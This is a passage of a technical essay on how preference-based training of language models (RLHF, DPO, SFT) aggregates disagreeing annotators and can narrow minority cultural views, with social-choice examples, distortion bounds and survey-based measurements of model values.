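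The Borda winner can also be defended. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones, and nobody in the example ranks C last. The classic criticism is that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. C is acceptable to nearly everyone partly because it avoids the parent's question about where the grandfather is now.

The phrase "majoritarian compromise", which Shapira and colleagues use for the result of pooled training, therefore combines two outcomes that don't always occur together. The larger camp wins if the candidates offer only a choice between two camps, but a widely acceptable middle answer can win if it is among the candidates, even though a majority would vote against it.

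The winner can also depend on the mix of candidates. In the example, C wins only if A makes up more than a tenth of the candidates, because C's advantage comes from everyone preferring it to A. If A is rarer, B wins. Going by the figures from Zhang and colleagues, only about one model answer in 25 was traditional, and at that rate the majority's favourite would win.

Annotators can change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. This is a known weakness of the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues say it carries over to preference learning. In this example, B wins if more than 35% of all annotators like B best and pretend to prefer A to C.

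### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which can accidentally change the mix of candidates. For example, suppose we start with one copy each of A, B and C, then add eight paraphrases of B. A is now one candidate in eleven. If comparisons between two versions of the same reply count as ties, then even though no annotator has changed their mind, B overtakes C by 0.509 to 0.505.

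Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to such approximate clones. They propose weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Answers in a crowded region then count for less, so adding another near-copy hardly changes the scores. When they approximated both methods with neural networks, clones affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

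The remedy depends on how it measures the similarity of two answers. A measure based on wording might score "he is with God" and "he is with us" as nearly identical, but a devout parent would not see them that way.

### Ranks, votes and utilities

A Borda score averages an answer's position in each person's ranking. For C, that position is measured by the share of rival answers an annotator ranks below it. The share is one half for the 55% and 1 for the 45%, so the average is 0.725, the same Borda score as before. How strongly annotators prefer one answer to another does not directly affect the score.

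Averaging utilities would take into account how strongly people prefer one answer to another. An answer's utility is how much a person values it, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Suppose the 55% value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0, while the 45% value C at 1, A at 0.5 and B at 0. C then averages 0.945 and B averages 0.55. Now suppose everyone ranks the answers in the same order as before, but the 55% value C at only 0.1, and the 45% care little either way and value C at 0.2, A at 0.1 and B at 0. B still averages 0.55, but C falls to 0.145.

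The rankings are identical in both cases, so the comparisons are too, and no fitting method could use them to determine which reply people value more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of them from high-income families, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. Averaging utilities would keep the information in. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

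A well-known theoretical argument for averaging utilities comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) appeal to in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. According to the theorem, if society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not provide a way to put a devout parent's utility and a secular parent's on the same scale.

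Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by Borda score and by average utility gives the same result if individual deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Random error fits these conditions reasonably well, so the standard method is safest when disagreement is noise. Cultural disagreement fits them poorly, because someone who likes one religious consolation will probably like others, and people differ more about mentions of heaven than about a neutral expression of sympathy.

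Developers can also introduce majority rule without changing the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. The split between B and C then appears in the data as a win for B. A reward model fitted to such data follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. B beats both A and C, C beats only A, and A beats neither, so B now comes first.

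| Rule | What it combines | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard fit to all the comparisons) | Each person's ranking of the answers | C |
| Copeland (fit to majority votes) | The number of rivals an answer beats | B |
| Average utility | How much each person values each answer | B or C, depending on strength of feeling |

This distinction helps reconcile some conflicting statements in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to finding a Copeland winner, but this fits only data that record a single verdict per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if one evaluator labels each comparison. There are then no percentages to average, but an evaluator drawn at random would still side with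 the minority on B and C 45% of the time.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks red above blue above green, another ranks green above red above blue, and a third ranks blue above green above red. Each colour then beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three tie under both Borda and Copeland. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training would probably give one colour a slightly higher reward and bias the model towards it. A model's default answer to a question that divides people could therefore be the result of chance.

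### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, but hidden context also includes the date of the judgement, momentary mistakes and the instructions the annotator was following.

They tested what happens when a reward model isn't told which instructions annotators followed. They used Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together. They showed each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the pooled one 25.1%.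 On ordinary requests, the three models agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time, respectively. The pooled model had mixed the two standards, though these came from different instructions rather than different cultures.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean and a variance instead of a single score. They then calculate how much of the total variation in scores is explained by differences between the answers. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method can therefore detect that there is hidden context even if nobody recorded it, but it can't identify what that context is or which annotators hold which view.

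Developers can use the extra information by scoring each answer pessimistically, near the bottom of its estimated range. In another version of the method, this reduced the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness. Pessimistic scoring makes sense when the disagreement is between helpfulness and safety. When the disagreement is cultural, it would penalise any reply that people disagree about, and so favour bland consolations even more strongly than Borda does.

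### When the reward model cannot score answers freely

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. But a real reward model calculates all its scores from one set of parameters, because it must also score answers that no annotator has seen. Real data are also sparse, so the model has to apply what it learned from other prompts.

Luise Ge and colleagues's *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies a simple case in which each answer has fixed features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. It proves that a reward model fitted in the standard way can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a six-answer example in which this happens, although the reward model could have reproduced the majority's ranking of all six.

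The failure arises because the reward model uses the same weights for every comparison. Suppose annotators usually prefer warmer replies, so the fitted model gives warmth a large weight. Two replies may differ mainly in accuracy, with the less accurate one slightly warmer. If few other comparisons depend on accuracy, the model may score the worse reply higher, because correcting this pair would add more error on other comparisons than it would remove here.

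Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Still, the proofs mean that a preference can disappear in training even when no majority opposed it.

### How far pooling can fall short of the best average

Even if comparisons can't identify the answer with the highest average utility, pooled training might usually come close. Researchers measure the possible shortfall as distortion:

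distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model, in the worst case.

A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means the model may deliver only a third of the best possible average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated bounds for a population in which each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1. Each person chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The number η describes how closely choices follow utilities. If people pick their least valued answer over their most valued one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6. (The papers on distortion write β for this number, which is unrelated to optimisation strength.)

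Some loss is unavoidable under these assumptions. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η) in some population. This bound is about 2.34 when η is 4.6. The proof relies on choices understating strong feelings. Suppose 2.3% of people value a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group chooses the special answer 99% of the time and everyone else is almost indifferent, so every pair of answers splits close to 50–50. The special answer has more than twice the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

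Knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator could help. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can reveal which types of people the population contains. Most annotators make far more than two, but standard training does not use the link between them.

Gölz and colleagues first considered RLHF without a KL penalty, which trains the model to always give the Borda winner. The worst-case distortion then grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². At η = 4.6, their upper bound is about 5.5. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

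Distortion can be much worse, growing exponentially with η, when the model has to stay close to its starting point. The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. Answer c is very common among the candidates, but the starting model almost never gives it, so training can only shift probability between a and b. Most people value c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0. A small minority values b at 1 and both a and c at 0.

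Since almost all comparisons involve c, the rewards of a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. The majority almost never chooses either of them over c, so the minority's votes can put b ahead. With η at 4.6, a minority of 5% and c about a hundred times as common as a or b, training would favour b even though a's average utility is roughly four times as high. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise preferences directly instead of fitting scores, achieves the best possible bound on distortion in all these settings.

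*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues in reply that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range. In what it calls a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting model. If that ratio never exceeds 10, B is about 2.3, and if it never exceeds 100, B is about 4.6. If the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

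Both sets of results can be true. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch between the distributions, and their exponential example depends on an extreme one. They explicitly left open what happens when the distributions match. Oko and colleagues answered that question for clipped rewards and showed that the loss grows only moderately with the mismatch. They conclude that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree.

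Which result is closer to practice depends on how developers collect their comparisons. If they draw the candidates independently from the model they are about to train, the distributions match and the more favourable result is relevant. If they reuse a public dataset such as PRISM, whose opening answers come from 21 other models, the distributions don't match. The negatively correlated sampling that Zhang and colleagues recommend also makes the candidates depend on one another, so it doesn't meet the conditions of the Borda theorem, and developers who use it can't rely on the guarantee for matched, independent samples.

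A model can have low distortion without preserving cultural differences. If one reply has the highest average utility, a model that gives it to everyone has a distortion of 1. Average utility can also be high while some groups' utility is low. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that even the optimal guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups of users.

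## How optimisation enlarges a small majority

Even if a reward model accurately records a 55–45 split, a language model trained on it may give the larger group's answer nearly every time. This happens because optimisation turns differences in reward into differences in how often the model gives each answer. If training works perfectly, a short formula describes the result.

### The best model under a KL penalty

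Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and π(y) the probability after training. In these terms, the RLHF objective introduced earlier is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence. The solution is standard, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives it along these lines:

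1. Multiply the objective by β, which does not move its maximum, and combine the logarithms. This gives Σ π(y) log(π₀(y) e^(βr(y)) / π(y)).
2. Let Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(βr(y)), and let π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective now equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).
3. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

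In other words, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of β times its reward, then rescales. Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^(β(r(A) − r(B))).

### A 55–45 split

Suppose the model can offer the bereaved parent only a secular or a religious consolation, and 55% of annotators prefer the secular one. The reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, so training multiplies the odds of a secular reply by (55/45)^β. If the starting model gives each reply half the time, the trained model gives the secular one 55% of the time at β = 1, about 88% at β = 10 and about 98% at β = 20.

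At β = 1, the model reproduces the annotators' division exactly, even though it learned from a single pooled reward. The pooled reward therefore still contains the minority's share, and stronger optimisation removes that share from the model's answers. With a narrower majority, the same happens at a higher β. If the split is 51–49, the larger group's answer reaches 98% at β = 100.

The starting model matters as well. The table shows how often the trained model gives the reply that 55% of annotators prefer.

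| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 24% | 70% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | 99.6% |

The top row could describe a religious majority whose model rarely writes religious answers. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about 4% of finished models' answers were traditional. At β = 10 the majority's preferred reply is still uncommon, so a user would see a secular slant that most annotators voted against. The slant from pretraining and SFT largely remains until optimisation is strong enough to replace it with the preference of whichever side scores higher.

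The exact match at β = 1 also depends on there being only two answers. In the earlier example with three replies, B was the first choice of 55% of annotators, but the compromise C scored about 0.53 above B, and B scored about 0.99 above A. If all three start out equally likely, the model gives C 55% of the time, B 33% and A 12% at β = 1, and gives C 99.5% of the time at β = 10. Optimisation enlarges the lead of the answer with the highest reward, which need not be the majority's favourite.

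It is hard to place real training in the table because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Practitioners usually quote 1/β, the coefficient on the KL penalty. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, a public post-training codebase, so β is 20. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.001 as a common value, which corresponds to a β of 1,000.

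Some recent recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3, have no KL penalty. Lambert links this to training agents to use tools, and notes that rewards from automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than those from a reward model. A model that learns from its own answers also tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. We therefore can't conclude from the missing penalty that these models have collapsed on questions of value.

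### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (later published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*), use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. They assume that the language model can represent any distribution of answers and that training finds the true optimum. They also assume that the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so none of the bias they find comes from forcing a complex population into one reward function, which earlier work had often blamed.

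Without a penalty, optimisation turns a 51–49 preference into 100–0. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the trained model matches the preferences in the reward only if the starting model was equally likely to give each answer. If β is 10, any answer that more than 70% of people prefer ends up with over 99% of the probability, again from an even start. If the starting model never gives an answer, the trained model never gives it either, however many people prefer it. This kind of collapse can exclude the answer a majority prefers as easily as one a minority prefers, so it is a failure to correct the starting model.

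To see whether starting models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt in a test set with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, and compared the responses' probabilities. The starting model often gave one response nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so a longer response is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

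This is weak evidence about perspectives, since the test compares two exact strings. A model can express the religious consolation in countless ways, each very improbable, and still give a religious reply half the time. To learn whether a starting model neglects a view, researchers would have to add up the probability of all the responses that express it.

### Mode collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue more broadly that common settings for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty often rule out multimodal solutions, in which all high-reward answers have a high probability. They argue that this can happen even with perfect optimisation, good data and unlimited computing power.

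This can happen in two situations. If two answers start out equally likely but have slightly different rewards, a weak penalty concentrates the model on the one with the higher reward. At β = 1,000, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the answers have equal rewards but start out unequally likely, training preserves the ratio between them at every value of β, so the rarer answer stays rarer.

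"Collapse" is a strong word for the second situation, because the optimal model is no more skewed between the two answers than the starting model was. RLHF just fails to reduce the skew, though this could still matter a great deal for cultural values. If annotators were evenly divided between the two consolations but the starting model gave the secular one 96% of the time, the model would still give it 96% of the time after RLHF.

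GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number in the right format. In all but one run, across a range of penalties, the model ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. No human preferences were involved, so averaging can't have been the cause. The formula can't fully explain the result either, because it predicts that equal rewards will preserve the original ratio. Some of the narrowing must have come from the training process, where an answer that happens to come up more often in the model's samples also gets reinforced more often.

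Their experiment on open-ended chat showed much less narrowing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on real users' prompts, then counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave to test questions. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after one standard method and 3.88 after another, with standard errors of about 0.24. Diversity of meaning fell by roughly an eighth, while diversity of wording rose. A finite training run may stop well short of the optimum, so the formula shows which way training pushes a model but doesn't predict how far the model will move.

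*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure. In idealised training, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes linearly, so if a reward gap persists, one answer eventually displaces the other. Training for longer can therefore have much the same effect as a larger β. Stopping early helps, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, it doesn't correct the biased target.

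*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof uses the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues, and the results appear to conflict only because the two papers define collapse differently. The proof would still hold for a model that gave a religious reply once in 10⁴³ conversations, which is too rare for any user to see.

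A more practical disagreement is about the direction of the penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so the penalty for dropping an answer altogether is limited. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, and the penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. In experiments on problems with checkable answers, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while forward KL produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither version was enough by itself.

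The 55–45 split suggests how both findings could be right. If the two replies start out equally likely, the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for forward KL gives 81% secular replies at β = 10 and 89% at β = 20, compared with 88% and 98% under reverse KL. At β = 1,000, the religious reply still appears in about one in 400 conversations under forward KL. Forward KL therefore slows the narrowing considerably but does not stop it.

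### What SFT and DPO do to the same split

SFT has no reward to amplify, and a model at its optimum reproduces the distribution of the example answers, regardless of how the starting model answered. If 55% of the examples for the parent's question are secular and 45% religious, that model gives secular replies 55% of the time. If a prompt has only one example, the model gives that writer's answer, and the writer may well belong to the minority.

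DPO can be worked out from the formula for the optimum. Rearranged, it expresses the reward gap in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × [log(π(A) / π(B)) − log(π₀(A) / π₀(B))].

DPO replaces the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry loss with the right-hand side and adjusts π directly. When 55% of the choices favour A, the loss is lowest where the right-hand side equals ln(55/45). The odds of A are then the starting odds multiplied by (55/45)^β, as in RLHF.

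That result holds only if the data contain the split. If developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote, every recorded choice between A and B favours A. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum, so A's share approaches 100% at any β. A reward model trained on the same votes has the same problem, because the gap that best fits them is unlimited. In practice, early stopping and the need to fit other prompts keep the gap finite. The table compares the optimum under each method, starting from an even split between A and B.

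| Training | Secular replies |
|---|---|
| SFT on one secular example | 100% |
| SFT on one religious example | 0% |
| SFT on examples in a 55–45 ratio | 55% |
| RLHF or DPO on all the choices, β = 1 | 55% |
| RLHF or DPO on all the choices, β = 10 | 88% |
| RLHF or DPO on majority votes, any β | Approaches 100% |
| RLHF without a KL penalty | 100% |

A narrow default is therefore poor evidence that a developer averaged anyone's preferences. A single annotator who slightly but consistently favours secular replies would create a reward gap, and so would an AI judge that applies one written rule. Dierking and colleagues produced default collapse with SFT, RLHF and DPO by training models towards one side of a value question on data that contained no disagreement. When people disagree, averaging determines which answer gets the higher reward, but any source of unequal rewards can start the narrowing.

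SFT may also do more damage than reinforcement learning to what its training examples leave out. In a navigation experiment that Lambert describes, researchers trained a model on directions such as "north" and tested it on directions such as "left". Accuracy on the new task fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT, and rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning. The experiment tested a skill rather than a view, but it shows that the training method can matter as much as the preferences behind the data.

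### When narrowing is the purpose

Suppose the parent also asks whether to give a feverish child aspirin, which doctors generally advise against because of a rare but dangerous reaction. If 90% of annotators prefer the reply that warns against it, a model that matched them would recommend aspirin in one conversation out of ten. At β = 10, if the two replies started out equally likely, the model would recommend it in about one conversation out of 3.5 billion. Here amplification turns fallible judgements into reliable advice, and nobody would want the model to represent the other 10%.

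If 90% of annotators prefer the secular consolation and 10% the religious one, the reward gap is the same, so the religious reply disappears at the same rate as the bad medical advice. The formula depends only on starting probabilities, rewards and β, none of which records whether people rejected an answer because they found it false, dangerous or merely foreign to them.

The size of a disagreement also doesn't show whether it comes from mistakes or from differences in values. Annotators may split 55–45 on a difficult question of fact, where a developer would want the correct answer every time, and 90–10 on a question of faith. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of up to 37% among trained annotators in the 2022 projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, and such figures combine both kinds of disagreement.

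Xiao and colleagues therefore want a model to match people's preferences only on prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer. Somebody has to identify those prompts, and doing so is not always enough. For example, a few annotators might prefer to tell the children that their grandfather is being punished for his sins. A developer might want to remove this reply but keep the religious consolation, even though both answer the same question and could have the same low reward.

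## What measurements of trained models show

Researchers have to measure the values in models' answers to find out how far the range of those values has narrowed, and at which stage of training. The method can affect the result as much as the model does.

### Surveys, personas and open-ended questions

The simplest method is to ask a model a survey question, such as "How important is God in your life?", and compare the option it picks, or the probability it gives each option, with the answers of national samples. These tests are cheap and compare models directly with real people, but few users ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire.

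Researchers can also tell the model to answer as a particular person. One of Ziaei's personas is a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia with strongly traditional views. Personas provide evidence about variety between and within countries, but they reveal little about how the model treats a user who gives no background.

Open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use. The model gives advice or writes freely, and a judge, often another language model, scores the result. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the scores.

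Open-ended tests can find errors that a questionnaire would miss. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared models' advice on everyday dilemmas with World Values Survey data from the user's country. For German users, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, by 0.68 on the paper's scale. For Japanese users, it was less individualist by 0.43, or by 0.48 when three dilemmas about marriage and gender were left out. The paper attributes the Japanese result to an older stereotype of a hierarchical, group-oriented Japan that persists in English-language media. If so, the error comes from pretraining text and would arise even without averaging across annotators, but tests of finished models can't confirm that.

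Default outputs are also less uniformly Western than critics often suggest. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) asked for metaphors for abstract concepts, with and without naming a culture, and measured how similar the results were in meaning. The default metaphors for death, time and freedom were closer to the American ones than to those of at least one other culture. The default metaphors for success, and for freedom in other comparisons, were sometimes closer to those of a non-American culture.

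The slant is much stronger in product recommendations. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports odds near or above 7 to 1 in favour of American entities for GPT and Gemini models, and a smaller preference in the Chinese model DeepSeek. The paper infers that the training data are mainly responsible. That is plausible, but the companies also tune their models differently, so a comparison between companies can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

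### When the format changes the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much models' survey answers depend on how the questions are presented. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA, a set of cross-national survey questions assembled by Esin Durmus and colleagues in 2023. Five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question in several formats, such as with the options in reverse order or with instructions to give an option's number instead of its text.

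Neither change affects what a question means, but the changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A study could therefore find that a model's values resemble those of one country rather than another partly because of the layout of the options.

A second experiment tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 600 pairs of letters. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions, most of all on long-term orientation. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed the ratings on three dimensions, though not exactly the same three. A hiring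 manager and an applicant might reasonably have different preferences, so changing the role is a less convincing test than changing the order of the options. Ratings on power distance hardly moved under most changes, which suggests that some measurements are more stable than others.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. Mazeika's team had made the model choose between saving people from one country and people from another. When Khan's team offered a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored the same.

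GPT-4o's neutral answers do not necessarily reflect its values more accurately than its forced choices. The model may have learned that neutrality is a safe reply to such questions, and a forced choice may reveal a tendency that matters when a task does not allow a neutral answer. But neither result alone justifies a general claim about the model's values.

These experiments isolate the effect of measurement, because the model's training is identical in every format. They don't rule out effects of training, and Khan and colleagues do not consider cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. The practical lesson is to ask each question in several formats and to use the same formats for every model being compared. Using the same formats is difficult when one model is a base model, which has not been trained to follow chat instructions.

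### Closeness to a country, and spread that is only noise

A model can also match a country for reasons that have little to do with that country's culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models asked to represent different countries placed them all close together, near the middle of almost every value dimension. Such a model will look best aligned with the countries that really are near the middle.

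*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a similar problem with spread. None of the three models it tested was closest to the population of its country of origin. The paper attributes this to the wide spread of people's answers in Slovakia and the United States, which is hard for a language model to reproduce.

Question 164 of the World Values Survey, on the importance of God, shows how this works. A model that always answers 10 would be within about 0.3 points of Egyptians on average, because nearly all of them chose 10. Americans' answers vary so much that any single repeated answer would be off by at least 1.4 points on average. The model would seem to understand Egypt better, even if it gave the same answer for everybody.

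A wide spread can also mislead. A program that picked a number from 1 to 10 at random would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. On question 164, its dispersion ratio for the United States would be about 0.84, which looks good even though the program uses no information about Americans. A base model's wide spread may also be partly noise, because the model may have misinterpreted the task or may be reacting to irrelevant details of the prompt. If the ratio drops after post-training, the model may have lost minority views, become less erratic, or both.

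### Early comparisons with national opinion

The first influential measurements date from 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of base models and of models tuned on human feedback with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. According to Ziaei's summary, the tuned models leaned to the left of these groups and poorly reflected some of them, such as people aged 65 and over. Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionsQA and found that a model's answers were closer to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries than to opinion elsewhere. They tested a finished model, so they could not tell which stage of training produced the slant.

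Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared four post-trained chat models with the open base models they were built on, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's probabilities for the options matched the distribution of answers in each country. They then subtracted the match with another country from the match with the United States.

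| Advantage of the United States over | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

All four chat models shifted towards American opinion relative to these three countries, but not significantly relative to Germany or Australia. Before post-training, the models agreed more with Nigeria than with the United States. Afterwards, they agreed more with the United States.

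The shifts are consistent but small, and part of them could come from a change in how concentrated the model's probabilities are. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over the options will resemble a country whose people are divided, while a tuned model that concentrates on one option will resemble a country where most people choose it. The agreement score combines this effect with any real change in opinion.

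The results also don't isolate the effect of averaging. Three of the four chat models were trained on preferences from GPT-4 rather than from a group of people. Only Llama 2 Chat used human feedback, and Meta did not release an SFT-only version of it, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the human feedback stage from that of SFT.

On a language task where Ryan and colleagues could separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, SFT changed accuracy much more. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English, and had to guess the secret word. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time for each dialect. SFT raised its accuracy for all three, but unequally, by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

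### A biased reward model with little effect

Ryan and colleagues also asked whether a reward model passes on its own biases. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and paired each question with 181 possible answers, one for each country. The reward model behind Starling, one of the four chat models, ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries on average. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, the reward model's ranking correlated with the respondents' ranking at 0.93.

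Starling's own ranking of countries correlated poorly with the reward model's, but closely with those of the Mistral base model and other chat models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that when questions are unlike those in the preference-tuning data, the reward model has little influence and the tuned model keeps the tendencies of its base model.

This limits the averaging argument, because a skewed reward on some subject may have no effect if the training prompts never cover that subject. A reward model that favours secular consolation would therefore affect the trained model more if the training data included conversations about bereavement.

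The comparison is imperfect because the researchers based one ranking on the reward model's scores and the other on how predictable each text was to the language models. Predictability also depends on how common a country's name is, which could weaken the correlation even if some of the bias had carried over.

### How the spread changes from stage to stage

Ziaei's study of simulated survey respondents follows Llama 3.1 70B through the training that the research institute Ai2 used to turn it into Tulu 3, which consisted of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Ziaei tested each version on 10,000 persona-question pairs. The personas describe real respondents to the World Values Survey from 12 countries, and the six questions cover subjects such as confidence in government and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

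Five of the countries are Western: Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In the table, accuracy is the share of individual answers that the model predicted exactly. Distance is the average number of points on the answer scale that the simulated answers would have to move to match the real distribution.

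| Version | Accuracy | Distance | Dispersion ratio | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version tuned further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

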